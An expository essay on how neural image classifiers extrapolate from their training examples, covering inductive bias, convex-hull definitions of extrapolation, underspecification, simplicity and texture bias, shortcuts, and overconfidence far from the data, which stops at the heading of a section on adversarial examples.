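# How learned classifiers extrapolate from their training examples, and what adversarial examples show about it

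## What labelled examples leave undecided

A classifier is a function that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to each input. An image classifier, for example, might label a photograph "cat" or "ship". Programmers have had little success writing such functions for photographs by hand, so they use supervised learning, in which people label a collection of example inputs and a training procedure adjusts the function until its output agrees with the labels. The goal is for the function to label inputs that were not among the examples, but the examples alone do not determine the labels for those inputs.

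### From pixels to labels

A computer stores a colour picture 32 pixels wide and 32 pixels high as a list of 3,072 numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. Johnson (2019), in lecture slides on linear classifiers, treats each such picture as a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. This input space contains every possible picture of that size, including those that look like static. A classifier divides the space into decision regions and gives every point in a region the same label. The surface where the label changes is the decision boundary.

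The simplest classifiers compute a weighted sum for each label and output the label with the highest score. The slides of Stanford CS231n (2025), a university course on computer vision, give an example with three labels and an image of four pixels, whose values are 56, 231, 24 and 2. Each label has four weights and an offset. For "dog" the weights are 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0 and the offset is 3.2, so the score is 84 + 300.3 + 50.4 + 0 + 3.2 = 437.9. The same calculation gives −96.8 for "cat" and 60.75 for "ship" (the slide prints 61.95, which leaves out the ship offset of −1.2), so the classifier outputs "dog". The boundary between two labels is where their scores are equal. For weighted sums this boundary is flat (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, a hyperplane in more). A neural network stacks many layers of weighted sums with a simple nonlinear step between them, which lets the boundary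 bend.

The raw scores are called logits. To turn them into probabilities, most classifiers raise e to the power of each logit and divide each result by the sum of the results, an operation called softmax. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. The classifier's confidence is the probability of the label it outputs, here 67%. Confidence depends only on the gaps between the logits. The formula doesn't measure how far the input is from the training examples, so a network can assign 99% confidence to an input unlike any of them.

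Training needs a measure of error, called the loss, which is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. In the case just given, the loss is 0.41 if the first label is correct and 2.41 if the third is. The average loss over all the examples is a function L(w) of the network's weights w, and gradient descent lowers it in small steps. Each step computes, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it: w ← w − η∇L(w), where η sets the size of the step.

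A low training loss doesn't show that a network will classify new images well, because a large enough network can memorise its training examples. The textbook Deep Learning with Python demonstrates this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. When the labels are shuffled so that they are unrelated to the images, the training loss of even a fairly small network still falls, but its performance on other images does not improve. Practitioners therefore hold some labelled data back. They train on one part, use a validation set to tune choices such as the number of layers, and run the finished classifier on a test set used for neither. CIFAR-10, a common collection of small colour photographs, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images.

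Training and test images normally both come from the training distribution. A high test score is good evidence that the classifier's boundaries are sensible where images from that distribution lie, but it is not direct evidence about the rest of the input space.

### Counting the classifiers that fit

Many different classifiers can fit the same labelled examples. Suppose each input has three yes/no features, which record whether a thing is small, whether it is black, and whether it is alive. There are 2³ = 8 possible inputs. A classifier labels each one "dog" or "not dog", so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible classifiers. If a teacher labels four of the inputs, the other four could still get either label, so 2⁴ = 16 classifiers fit the teacher's examples without error.

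These sixteen also split evenly on each of the four inputs that the teacher left out, with eight labelling it "dog" and eight "not dog". A fifth label cuts the sixteen to eight, which still split four against four on each of the three remaining inputs. So if all fitting classifiers count equally, no number of labels gives any information about the unlabelled inputs. Learning requires something that favours certain fitting classifiers over others. This preference is called inductive bias.

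The number of possible concepts grows quickly with the number of properties. According to LessWrong's *Superexponential conceptspace*, n yes/no properties give 2ⁿ possible descriptions and 2^(2ⁿ) possible concepts, where a concept is any way of sorting the descriptions into members and non-members. In *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of AI, gives the example of a learner that has to pick out good days for tennis. Each day is described by its sky (sunny, cloudy or rainy), temperature, humidity and wind, the last three with two values each, which makes 24 kinds of day and 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 concepts. The learner sees three labelled days: two sunny, warm, humid ones that were good and a rainy, cold, humid one that was not. "Play when it is sunny" and "play when it is warm" both fit all three days, but they give different answers for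 a warm, cloudy day.

Yudkowsky then restricts the learner to rules that fix some of the attributes and ignore the others. There are only 109 such rules. A fifth attribute raises the number to 325, which nine examples could narrow to one if each eliminated about half of the remaining rules, since 2⁹ is 512. Even with forty yes/no attributes, about 64 examples could be enough, whereas an unrestricted learner would have to see every possible input, more than a trillion of them. But the restricted learner can't consider "Play when it is sunny or warm", which also fits the three days, so it will never find that rule even if it is the correct one.

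*Magical Categories* (Yudkowsky, 2008) considers pictures 256 pixels on a side in which each pixel is either black or white. Each picture has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible pictures, a number almost twenty thousand digits long. A concept is any way of dividing these pictures into members and non-members, which makes 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. A learner with no inductive bias would need a label for every possible picture to settle on one concept, and even a trillion labelled images would cover a negligible fraction of them.

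A fair objection is that nearly all of these concepts are patternless lists of pictures, which no sensible learning procedure would choose. Real images are also a tiny fraction of the possible ones. *Deep Learning with Python* notes that the input format of MNIST allows 256⁷⁸⁴ different arrays, very few of which look like digits, and that those few lie along smooth paths on which one digit gradually morphs into another. The book argues that this structure in the data does more to explain why networks generalise than any property of the networks. If so, a learner that prefers smooth and simple boundaries may do very well despite the number of possible concepts, though that number does show that the learner must have some such preference.

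A preference for simple rules doesn't remove the ambiguity either, as "sunny" and "warm" show. Yudkowsky retells an old story, which he warns may not be true, about researchers who trained a network to detect camouflaged tanks. They took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, trained the network on half of them, and found that it labelled the other half perfectly. In the army's own tests, it did no better than chance. The tanks had been photographed on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to distinguish the weather. Whether or not it happened, the story shows what a held-out test can miss. A rule that detects tanks and a rule that detects cloudy weather both fit all the photographs, because tanks and cloudy weather coincide in the training and test sets alike.

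An experiment in *Deep Learning with Python* shows that a classifier can learn accidental correlations in its training data. The book's code appends 784 values of random noise to the 784 pixel values of every MNIST digit, and builds a second dataset with 784 zeros appended instead. Neither addition carries any information about the digits. Yet the network trained with noise is about one percentage point less accurate on validation images than the one trained with zeros, because in a finite training set some of the noise correlates with the labels by chance.

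### Between the examples and beyond them

Interpolation is prediction between training examples, and extrapolation is prediction beyond them. It may seem that a classifier is reliable when it interpolates and unreliable only when it extrapolates. The usual way to make the distinction exact is to use the convex hull of the examples, which contains every weighted average of them. In two dimensions, this is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) defines interpolation as prediction inside the hull of the training examples and extrapolation as prediction outside it, and reports in a footnote finding no earlier definition in the machine-learning literature.

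Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, distinguishes two ways of going beyond the known points. If those points all lie on a line in a larger space, extrapolation goes past the last point while staying on the line, and hyperpolation leaves the line. On his account, infinitely many functions fit the data in both cases, and a constraint such as smoothness or a preference for simplicity narrows them down. The same is true of interpolation, though the common constraints tend to give good answers there.

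New images are hardly ever between the training examples, at least by the hull definition. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that in any data set with more than about 100 dimensions, a new point almost surely falls outside the hull of the training points. A point lies outside the hull if it is more extreme than every training point in even one direction, and a high-dimensional space has a great many directions. They cite a theorem for points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull tends to 1 if the number of training points exceeds 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if it falls short. As a rough guide, the formula gives a threshold of about eleven trillion examples for d = 100, and a 459-digit number for the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 picture.

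Photographs do not fill a ball evenly, so the three researchers also checked real data. They took the test images of MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet (a collection of more than a million photographs), kept only some of the pixel dimensions, and counted how many test images lay inside the training hull. The share fell exponentially as they kept more dimensions. It also fell as they kept more of the 512 numbers that a trained network computes from each image before picking a label. With 10 of those numbers, chosen at random, 90% of the ImageNet test images were inside the hull; with 20 it was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%. These networks still label test images well, so Balestriero and colleagues conclude that the hull is a poor guide to performance and call for a better geometric definition of extrapolation.

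Their critics mostly accept the geometric result but dispute what it means. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, objects that the space only appears to be high-dimensional. He trained small networks, with 128 units in the last layer before the output, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, then trained a second network to compress those 128 activations to 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers and reconstruct them. Eight numbers, sometimes four, were enough to keep the original accuracy. In a space that small, the vast majority of test images lay inside the convex hull of the training images.

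He also asked whether being inside the hull matters. With a bottleneck of 16 numbers, about half of the test images fell inside the hull, so he could compare them with those outside. Distance to the nearest training example was a much better predictor of correct labels than hull membership, whose effect varied between set-ups. (The weakest networks, simple ones on CIFAR-10, were exceptions for some measures of distance.) *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) had already suggested that a model may do better on a point just outside the hull, near known data, than on a point inside it where the data are sparse, though it held that outside points are usually harder in practice. *Over-parameterization* (2022) argues that image classifiers do extrapolate, even in a feature space of 64 dimensions, but that the extent is "significant yet limited".

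If extrapolation means falling outside the convex hull of the training examples, then every new image made only of black and white pixels counts as extrapolation. Each of Yudkowsky's pictures is a corner of a cube in 65,536 dimensions, and no corner of a cube lies in the hull of the other corners. A training picture with one pixel flipped therefore counts as extrapolation just as random static does, so the definition is of little use for finding where a classifier is likely to go wrong.

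Statisticians also define extrapolation by probability. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) calls a point an extrapolation point if it lies outside the support of the training distribution, roughly the region where examples can occur. By this definition, an ordinary test image is not an extrapolation point, whether or not it lies inside the hull of the training examples. The paper qualifies this definition as too sharp, because estimation is difficult even inside the support wherever a finite sample has few points.

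Distance seems to me the best of these guides, but using it requires choosing how to measure it. Bonnasse-Gahot measures distance between the activities of a trained network, and training has already fixed which differences between images count as large and which as small. Distance between raw pixels doesn't depend on training, but it matches human judgement badly. Sliding a photograph sideways by a few pixels may change almost every number in it, while nobody would give it a new label. The problem of the sixteen classifiers calls for a different sense of extrapolation, in which a classifier extrapolates when it labels an input that differs from the training examples in ways that the examples do not settle. Such an input may be near the examples or far from them, and inside or outside their hull.

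### Definitions and distinctions

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, reaches the same gap by considering what words mean. His essay *What is a definition, how can it be extrapolated?* starts with ostensive definition, in which someone points at examples and the learner generalises from them. Most children learn the word "dog" this way. Armstrong contrasts this with what he calls a distinction, which is defined relative to an environment, the subset of all possible objects that the learner expects to meet. A distinction is a function that returns "true" for members of a category in that environment and "false" for everything else in it. Its output for objects outside the environment doesn't affect whether it is a good distinction.

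Armstrong's example is a learner who grows up among small black dogs and has never seen any other kind of dog, any other black animal, or any other black object of that size. The question "Is it small and black?" then perfectly separates dogs from everything else the learner has seen. Later the learner meets dogs of all shapes and colours, and a lot of black rocks. Extending the original examples in the natural way leads to the usual category of dogs, but a learner who extends the distinction will call the rocks dogs and deny that white poodles are dogs. Armstrong thinks neural networks typically fail on unfamiliar data in this way, because they have learned a distinction when people wanted them to extend a definition.

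The contrast describes the failure well but gives no rule for avoiding it. "Dog" and "small and black" both fit all the small black dogs the learner has seen, so those examples don't favour either category. Armstrong's argument assumes there is one natural way to extend the examples, though he grants there could be many. He also gives a case in which the result depends on whether the category is extended in stages or all at once. A learner whose second environment contains wolves and Saint Bernards might reasonably decide that "dog" covers both. Extending that enlarged category to all animals would give something like "dogs and wolves", whereas extending the first examples directly to all animals would have given only dogs.

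People bring a good deal of knowledge to labelled examples that the examples themselves don't contain. On Armstrong's account, a child who meets a dog for the first time already knows that living things move, change posture and are the same animal the next day. The child classes the dog as a living thing, and doesn't consider rocks as possible dogs. Yudkowsky makes the related point that a training set of photographs of ordinary smiles and frowns doesn't determine whether a tiny molecular model of a smiling face counts as a smile. A machine's answer depends on how it generalises, but whether that answer is correct depends on what people want the category for.

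Plato is said to have defined man as a featherless biped, and Diogenes to have responded by plucking a chicken and presenting it as Plato's man. Armstrong reads the definition as a distinction that worked in Athens, and the chicken as an adversarial example, an input deliberately made to break the rule while everyone can still see what it is. Plato then added "with broad flat nails" to the definition. He didn't consider whether the chicken might be human, so he was evidently judging by something other than his definition.

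The best-known adversarial example for a neural network starts with a photograph of a panda, which the network labels correctly. After a change to the pixels too small for people to see, the same network labels the picture a gibbon with high confidence. A classifier that labels both versions "panda" could have fitted the training photographs just as well. Something other than the labelled photographs must therefore determine which classifier training produces, whether that is the form of the network, the way training adjusts it, or the people who set up both.

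## How training settles what the examples do not

A neural network's architecture, meaning the type, size and arrangement of its layers, limits which classifiers it can represent. Gradient descent ends at one of those that fit the examples. It starts from random weights and usually computes each step from a small random batch of examples, so two runs on the same data finish with different weights. Programmers control most of this randomness through the random seed, a number that starts the random number generator.

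Two networks that differ only in their random seed can have the same test accuracy and still label the same image differently. *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (Sarwate, 2023) calls this churn and lists parallel calculation on graphics processors as another source of randomness in training. Because test accuracy doesn't show the difference, the paper proposes comparing the spread of logit gaps from run to run.

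### Equal scores, different classifiers

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many classifiers that score about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, almost everyone is still susceptible, and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. One can therefore estimate this difference from early case counts, but not β or D separately. Both β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, yet the first epidemic peaks with about 30% of the population infectious at once and the second with less than 5%. When D'Amour and colleagues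 fitted such a model by gradient descent, the peak it predicted depended on the initial value of D.

To look for the same problem in image classifiers, they trained ResNet-50, a standard network, fifty times on ImageNet, changing only the seed. They also took BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger collection of images, and ran its final stage of training thirty times with different random choices. They then tested all eighty networks on two sets of harder images. ImageNet-C adds corruptions such as pixelation to ImageNet test photographs, and ObjectNet shows familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives the mean accuracy on each set, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

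| Test images | ResNet-50 (50 runs) | BiT (30 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 runs varies about twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A run's accuracy on ordinary images did not predict how well it would do on the corrupted images, since none of the correlations differed reliably from zero. On average, two ResNet-50 runs disagree on about 24.5% of the ordinary test images from the classes that ImageNet and ObjectNet share, and on about 50.9% of the ObjectNet images.

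Still, the runs have much more in common than is clear from these comparisons. Pixelation lowers the average ResNet-50's accuracy by some 56 percentage points, and a spread of 2.4 points between seeds is small beside that. On ObjectNet, two runs agree on 49.1% of the images, but both can be right on at most about 26%, so they give the same wrong label on at least 23%. The seed determines some of what the examples leave open, but a larger part seems to depend on the training images, the architecture and gradient descent, which all fifty runs share.

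D'Amour and colleagues found a similar pattern in networks built for practical use. They trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease, differing only in the random starting weights of the final stage. Performance varied more between networks on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set (p = 0.007). The evidence was weaker for ten networks for skin conditions. Differences between those networks were no larger than sampling noise would produce, except on one skin type (p = 0.03), and the researchers call this analysis exploratory.

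The clearest case outside images involves BERT, a language model that researchers trained a hundred times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All hundred networks scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on the test set. For each network, the researchers measured the correlation between how strongly its answers linked particular professions with women and the actual share of women in those professions. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Some networks had come to depend on gender stereotypes much more than others, a difference that could not be seen in their test scores.

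A theoretical result in the same paper is closer to the panda example. D'Amour and colleagues analysed simple networks in which the first layer is random and only the second learns. Two such networks with different first layers have nearly the same error on ordinary data. But someone who knows either network's first layer can choose a small shift, the same for every input, that roughly triples that network's error and hardly affects the other's.

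### The pull of the simplest feature

Colour alone separates most pictures of white swans from pictures of bears, although it fails on polar bears. Shape works for nearly all of them but needs a more complicated boundary. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) use this example in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* to ask which feature gradient descent will use when a simple one and a complicated one both predict the label. Earlier researchers had suggested that networks generalise well because training favours simple classifiers, but had left "simple" vague. Shah and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone.

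They built artificial data to match this definition. The simplest feature, the linear one, is a single number that lies between −1 and −0.1 for one class and between 0.1 and 1 for the other, so one cut at zero separates them. In a "5-slab" feature, the two classes alternate across five stretches of the number line, so a classifier needs four cuts. Each example had one linear feature and 49 5-slab features, and each of the fifty determined the label perfectly.

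To find out which features a trained network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled a feature's values among the test examples, which removes its connection to the label. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the network's performance to chance. Shuffling all 49 slab features at once did not change its performance, and even the logits stayed essentially the same. This happened with several architectures, including with 249 slab features and only one linear feature. When the researchers removed the linear feature from the data, networks trained on the same number of examples learned to use the slabs and reached 100% accuracy.

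A small calculation suggests how gradient descent can produce such an extreme result. Let the label y be −1 or +1, and let feature A equal y. Feature B is 0 when y is −1, and is −1 or +1 equally often when y is +1. Either feature is enough to determine the label, A by its sign and B by whether it is zero. While the weights are still close to zero, the update to each weight is roughly proportional to the average of the label times the feature. This average is 1 for A and 0 for B, because B is 0 when y is −1 and its positive and negative values cancel when y is +1. The weight on A therefore grows from the first step while the weight on B hardly moves. Once the weight on A is large enough to give every example a low loss, little gradient remains to change the weight on B.

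Shah and colleagues proved a result of this kind for networks with one hidden layer. Each example in their data had d numbers, of which one was a linear feature, one was a slab feature with three stretches and the rest were noise. After training, the weights on the linear feature were larger than those on the slab feature by a factor that grows roughly as √d. The result holds even if the linear feature separates the classes by a much smaller gap than the slab feature does. A network that relies on the feature with the small gap is less robust, because a smaller change to an input can move it across the boundary.

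A second experiment used real images, each with a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph. One class paired the digit 0 with a car, and the other paired the digit 1 with a truck. Four well-known architectures reached 100% accuracy, and replacing the photographs with random ones did not change their outputs. Yet one of the four, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% when it had to separate the cars from the trucks without the digits.

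Shah and colleagues also added noise to the linear feature, so that it predicted the label only 95% of the time, and combined it with seven-stretch slab features that were always right. The networks still relied on the linear feature alone and got about 95% of the test examples right. An extensive search over learning rates and other settings didn't help. A preference for simple boundaries can thus reduce accuracy even on new examples from the training distribution, where researchers usually credit it with improving generalisation.

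This argument is weaker for real photographs, because their features don't come in separate blocks. Two features that each determine the label completely are probably rare, and without them some loss would remain after the network had learned only one. Shah and colleagues only conjecture that their conclusions extend to other data. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023), Morwani, Batra and colleagues note that the earlier demonstrations used partly artificial images because the field had no general and rigorous definition of a feature. They provide one and show the bias in networks with one hidden layer, which are much shallower than practical image classifiers. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) extends the concern to data with no obvious misleading feature. If one group of examples is more complex for the network than another, the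 bias can harm performance on the more complex group even when the training data contain equal numbers of both.

### Texture and shape

A photograph of a cat shows both the cat's outline and the texture of its fur. Either could identify the animal, so ordinary photographs don't reveal which one a classifier uses. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis et al., 2018) separated the two with style transfer, which redraws one image in the texture of another. In one of the paper's pictures, a cat has the skin of an elephant, and a ResNet-50 labels it "Indian elephant" with 63.9% confidence.

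The researchers made 1,280 such pictures from sixteen everyday categories and showed them to people in a laboratory and to four convolutional networks (CNNs, which apply the same small filters at every position in the image). Each person saw a picture for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on a category. The researchers stressed that there was no right or wrong answer. When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. The networks' figures were 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. These percentages exclude answers that matched neither, which were common for both people and networks because many of the pictures were hard to recognise.

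Geirhos and colleagues also tested silhouettes and line drawings, on which the networks did much worse than people. That result alone is ambiguous, because a network trained on photographs may do badly on any drawing. The pictures with conflicting cues are better evidence because they keep much of the look of natural photographs, and because all four networks had correctly labelled the original images used to make them.

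These networks may rely on texture because it is enough for the task. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with BagNets, networks whose design limits them to small patches of an image, so they cannot use an object's overall shape. A BagNet with patches of only 9 by 9 pixels still had the correct ImageNet label among its top five guesses 70.0% of the time.

If so, different training images should produce a different preference. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label, and trained a ResNet-50 on the result. When shape and texture conflicted, this network chose the shape 81% of the time, compared with 22% for the one trained on ordinary ImageNet. The repainted images were harder to classify, and the small-patch BagNet reached only 10.0% top-five accuracy when trained and tested on them. The ResNet-50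 trained on repainted images reached 82.6% top-five accuracy on ordinary ImageNet, whereas the one trained on ordinary ImageNet reached only 16.4% on the repainted version. The network trained on repainted images also held up better under almost every distortion tested, apart from blurring.

The four networks in the original comparison come from papers published between 2012 and 2015, so their percentages describe an early generation of image classifiers and are a poor guide to the large vision models that followed. The retraining experiment is still more informative, because it kept the architecture fixed and changed what the examples left undecided, and most of the preference for texture disappeared.

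Other researchers have compared architectures by looking at their decision boundaries. Any three images define a flat plane through the input space, and colouring each point of the plane by the label the network assigns it gives a picture of the decision regions. *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (Somepalli and colleagues, 2022) used such planes to compare networks across seeds and architectures. A plane covers only two of the thousands of dimensions in which a boundary can bend. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and Kümmerer, 2026) instead measured boundaries directly in the high-dimensional input space, and reports that the training method affects a boundary's curvature and its distance from the images significantly more than the architecture or the test accuracy does. That fits the texture experiment, in which the same ResNet-50 architecture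 produced two very different classifiers.

### Shortcuts and the tank story

Researchers call a feature a shortcut if it predicts the label in the training and test data but stops doing so where people want to use the classifier. The usual example, a network that was supposed to find tanks but learned to recognise cloudy weather, almost certainly never existed. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay on the website gwern.net, traces written versions of the story back to 1992 and finds no primary source for any of them. The versions differ on whether the network had learned to detect the weather, the angle of the shadows, or the brightness of two rolls of film developed differently. They also differ on its task, which in some versions was to tell American tanks from Russian ones, or real tanks from plywood copies. The essay suggests that the story grew out of a question the computer scientist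 Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s, when he speculated about what an early network might have learned.

In a newer story of this kind, a network learned to tell wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. The network did exist, but researchers had trained it badly on purpose, to test whether people would notice the fault once they saw an explanation of its decisions. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, told a better-attested anecdote about a friend's machine that could tell Bach's chorales from those by music students. Minsky noticed that the two sets of scores differed in the notes printed in one corner of each page, and his friend confirmed that the machine had been using them.

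*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* argues that dataset bias is real but that the tank story exaggerates it, and recommends using documented cases. D'Amour and colleagues cite one such case, a 2019 report by Winkler and colleagues that a network for diagnosing skin cancer relied heavily on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions.

The ink differs from the weather in the tank story because a doctor may have drawn the marks in response to something the photograph doesn't show. If so, the ink carries information that nothing else in the picture does, and the most accurate possible classifier for those photographs has to use it. Changing the seed or preferring more complicated features would not help. In the tank story, a classifier that recognised tanks would have scored just as well as one that recognised clouds, and training happened to produce the wrong one. D'Amour and colleagues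 reserve the word "underspecification" for this second kind of failure, where a good classifier was among those that fit but nothing in the training procedure favoured it. Some shortcuts are also patterns that people can't see, which the section "Predictive patterns that people do not notice" discusses.

### Confidence along a straight line

The features a network has learned also determine what it does with inputs far from any example. Most image classifiers use a unit called the ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. This makes the network piecewise linear. For any input, some units are on and the rest are off, and as long as that pattern stays the same, every logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus an offset. The boundaries where units switch divide the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, each with its own weighted sums.

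Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, worked out what this implies for confidence. For an input x, the point αx moves away from the origin along a straight line as the number α grows. The regions are convex, so the line can't leave one and later return to it. There are only finitely many regions, so the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From then on, the logit for each label k is α(vₖ·x) + aₖ, where vₖ and aₖ are the weights and the offset for that label in the last region, and vₖ·x is the weighted sum of the input's values.

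As α grows, the offsets become negligible and the label with the largest vₖ·x gets the highest score. Its score exceeds that of any other label j by α(vₖ − vⱼ)·x plus a constant, so the gap grows without limit. Softmax gives this label a confidence of 1/(1 + Σ e^(−gap)), where the sum runs over the other labels. Every term in the sum shrinks to zero, so the confidence approaches 1. The theorem holds for almost every direction, provided only that no two labels have identical weights in the region.

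Suppose a network with a one-dimensional input x has learned the logits 2x and −2x from examples near x = 1 and x = −1. The gap between the logits is 4x, so for positive x the confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−4x)). This is 0.60 at x = 0.1, close to the boundary, and 0.98 at x = 1, among the examples. At x = 10 it differs from 1 by only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, although there are no examples nearby, because the confidence depends on the distance from the boundary and not on the distance from the examples.

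A common remedy for overconfidence is to divide all the logits by a fixed number, called the temperature. In the example, a temperature of 10 lowers the confidence at x = 10 to 0.98, but the confidence at x = 100 is still almost exactly 1. Hein and colleagues conclude that no such adjustment to the output can solve the problem, and that only changing the architecture would.

Other architectures behave differently. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a sum of bumps that are centred on the training examples and fade with distance. With logits of 4e^(−(x−1)²) and 4e^(−(x+1)²), the confidence at x = 1 is also 0.98. At x = 10 both logits are nearly zero and the confidence is 0.50, the lowest possible with two labels. Both classifiers fit examples at 1 and −1 equally well, so the difference at x = 10 comes entirely from the form of the function.

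*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) analysed gradient descent in very wide ReLU networks and showed that, along any direction from the origin, the network's output converges to a straight line. A network that closely fits a curve over the range of its examples will therefore continue it as a straight line further out, and its predictions will be wrong wherever the true relationship keeps curving.

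Pixel values have a fixed minimum and maximum, however, so multiplying an image by a large enough number makes it invalid. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't apply directly to images, and they measured how much scaling is needed in practice. They multiplied the pixel values of random noise images until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for a collection of photographed house numbers. Most of the results were no longer valid images, but when the researchers moved them back into the permitted range, more than 98% still received a confidence above 95%.

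They also tried to fix the problem by filling half of each training batch with noise images and penalising confident answers on those images and their close neighbours. The factor for CIFAR-10 rose from 8.1 to 45.3 with no loss of test accuracy, but the factor for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, stayed at 9.9. Such training can push the overconfident region further out but can't remove it as long as the network is piecewise linear.

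### Drift toward a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) reported a seemingly opposite result in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. As inputs become less like the training data, the outputs of many networks drift toward a fixed value, close to the best prediction the network could make without using the input. For a classifier, that prediction gives each label a probability equal to its frequency in the training set. With ten equally common classes, each gets 10%, so the classifier becomes less confident as its outputs approach these values.

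Kang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, using convolutional networks for images and a transformer (the architecture behind most language models) for text. The shifts included noise, blur, sketches of objects that the networks had been trained to recognize in photographs, and product reviews by new groups of customers. They measured the size of each shift by how well a simple classifier could learn to tell the shifted inputs from the training inputs. The easier the two were to tell apart, the closer the network's predictions came to the constant.

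In Kang and colleagues' explanation, each layer of a trained network responds strongly to a few directions in its input, and the training images produce activations that lie mostly along those directions. An unfamiliar image produces activations less aligned with them, so the layer's weighted sums are smaller. The next layer receives a weaker signal and weakens it further. By the last layers, little of the image-dependent signal remains, and the output comes mainly from the offsets that each layer adds regardless of the input. Kang and colleagues checked this last step by replacing the signal at a late layer with zeros, and the output was close to the best answer one could give without seeing the image.

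Shrinking logits alone would also make a classifier less confident, so lower confidence doesn't show that its outputs drift toward a constant. Some of the networks tested could separate the two explanations because they predicted a quantity together with its uncertainty, and the best constant prediction, made without seeing the input, has a large uncertainty. On unfamiliar inputs the predicted uncertainty went up, as the drift would require. It would have gone down if the outputs had merely shrunk.

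The two findings are compatible, because the effect on confidence depends on the direction in which an input moves away from the examples. Let an input have two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and let the logits again be 2x₁ and −2x₁, so that the second coordinate has no effect. The examples lie near (1, 0) and (−1, 0). An input at (10, 0) gets a confidence of almost exactly 1, while an input at (0, 10) gets 0.50, although both are equally far from the origin. Hein and colleagues multiply an input by larger and larger numbers, which amplifies whatever the network responds to in it. The shifts that Kang and colleagues studied keep pixel values in roughly the usual range and replace familiar patterns with others to which the network responds less.

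Both effects appear in the measurements by Hein and colleagues. Their CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 94.9% on its own test images, 80.0% on photographs of house numbers and 82.5% on smoothed random noise. Confidence fell on unfamiliar images, as Kang and colleagues would expect, but stayed far above the 10% that would result from spreading it evenly over the ten classes. Hein and colleagues then searched near each noise image for the version that the network was most confident about, changing each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average confidence rose to practically 100%.

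The theorem therefore applies to piecewise-linear networks as inputs grow without limit, and it doesn't establish how large an input must be before the confidence becomes extreme. It doesn't cover many transformers, which aren't piecewise linear because they rescale their activations by an amount that depends on the input. The drift toward a constant is a tendency in averages over many shifted inputs, and Kang and colleagues say that they can't yet fully characterise when to rely on it. One of their networks, which estimated people's ages from photographs of faces, didn't always follow this tendency. Blurring the photographs moved its estimates toward the constant, but adding speckled noise moved them away, toward higher ages. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can thus produce a strong response if it contains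 more of a feature that the network uses.

Someone can also add that feature deliberately. Kang and colleagues altered MNIST digits with the fast gradient sign method, which uses the network's gradient to choose the change to each pixel. A simple classifier could tell the altered digits from the training digits, which counts as a shift by the paper's measure. The predictions should therefore have moved toward the constant, but they moved away from it, and the activations in every layer were larger than those for the original digits.

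## How a panda becomes a gibbon

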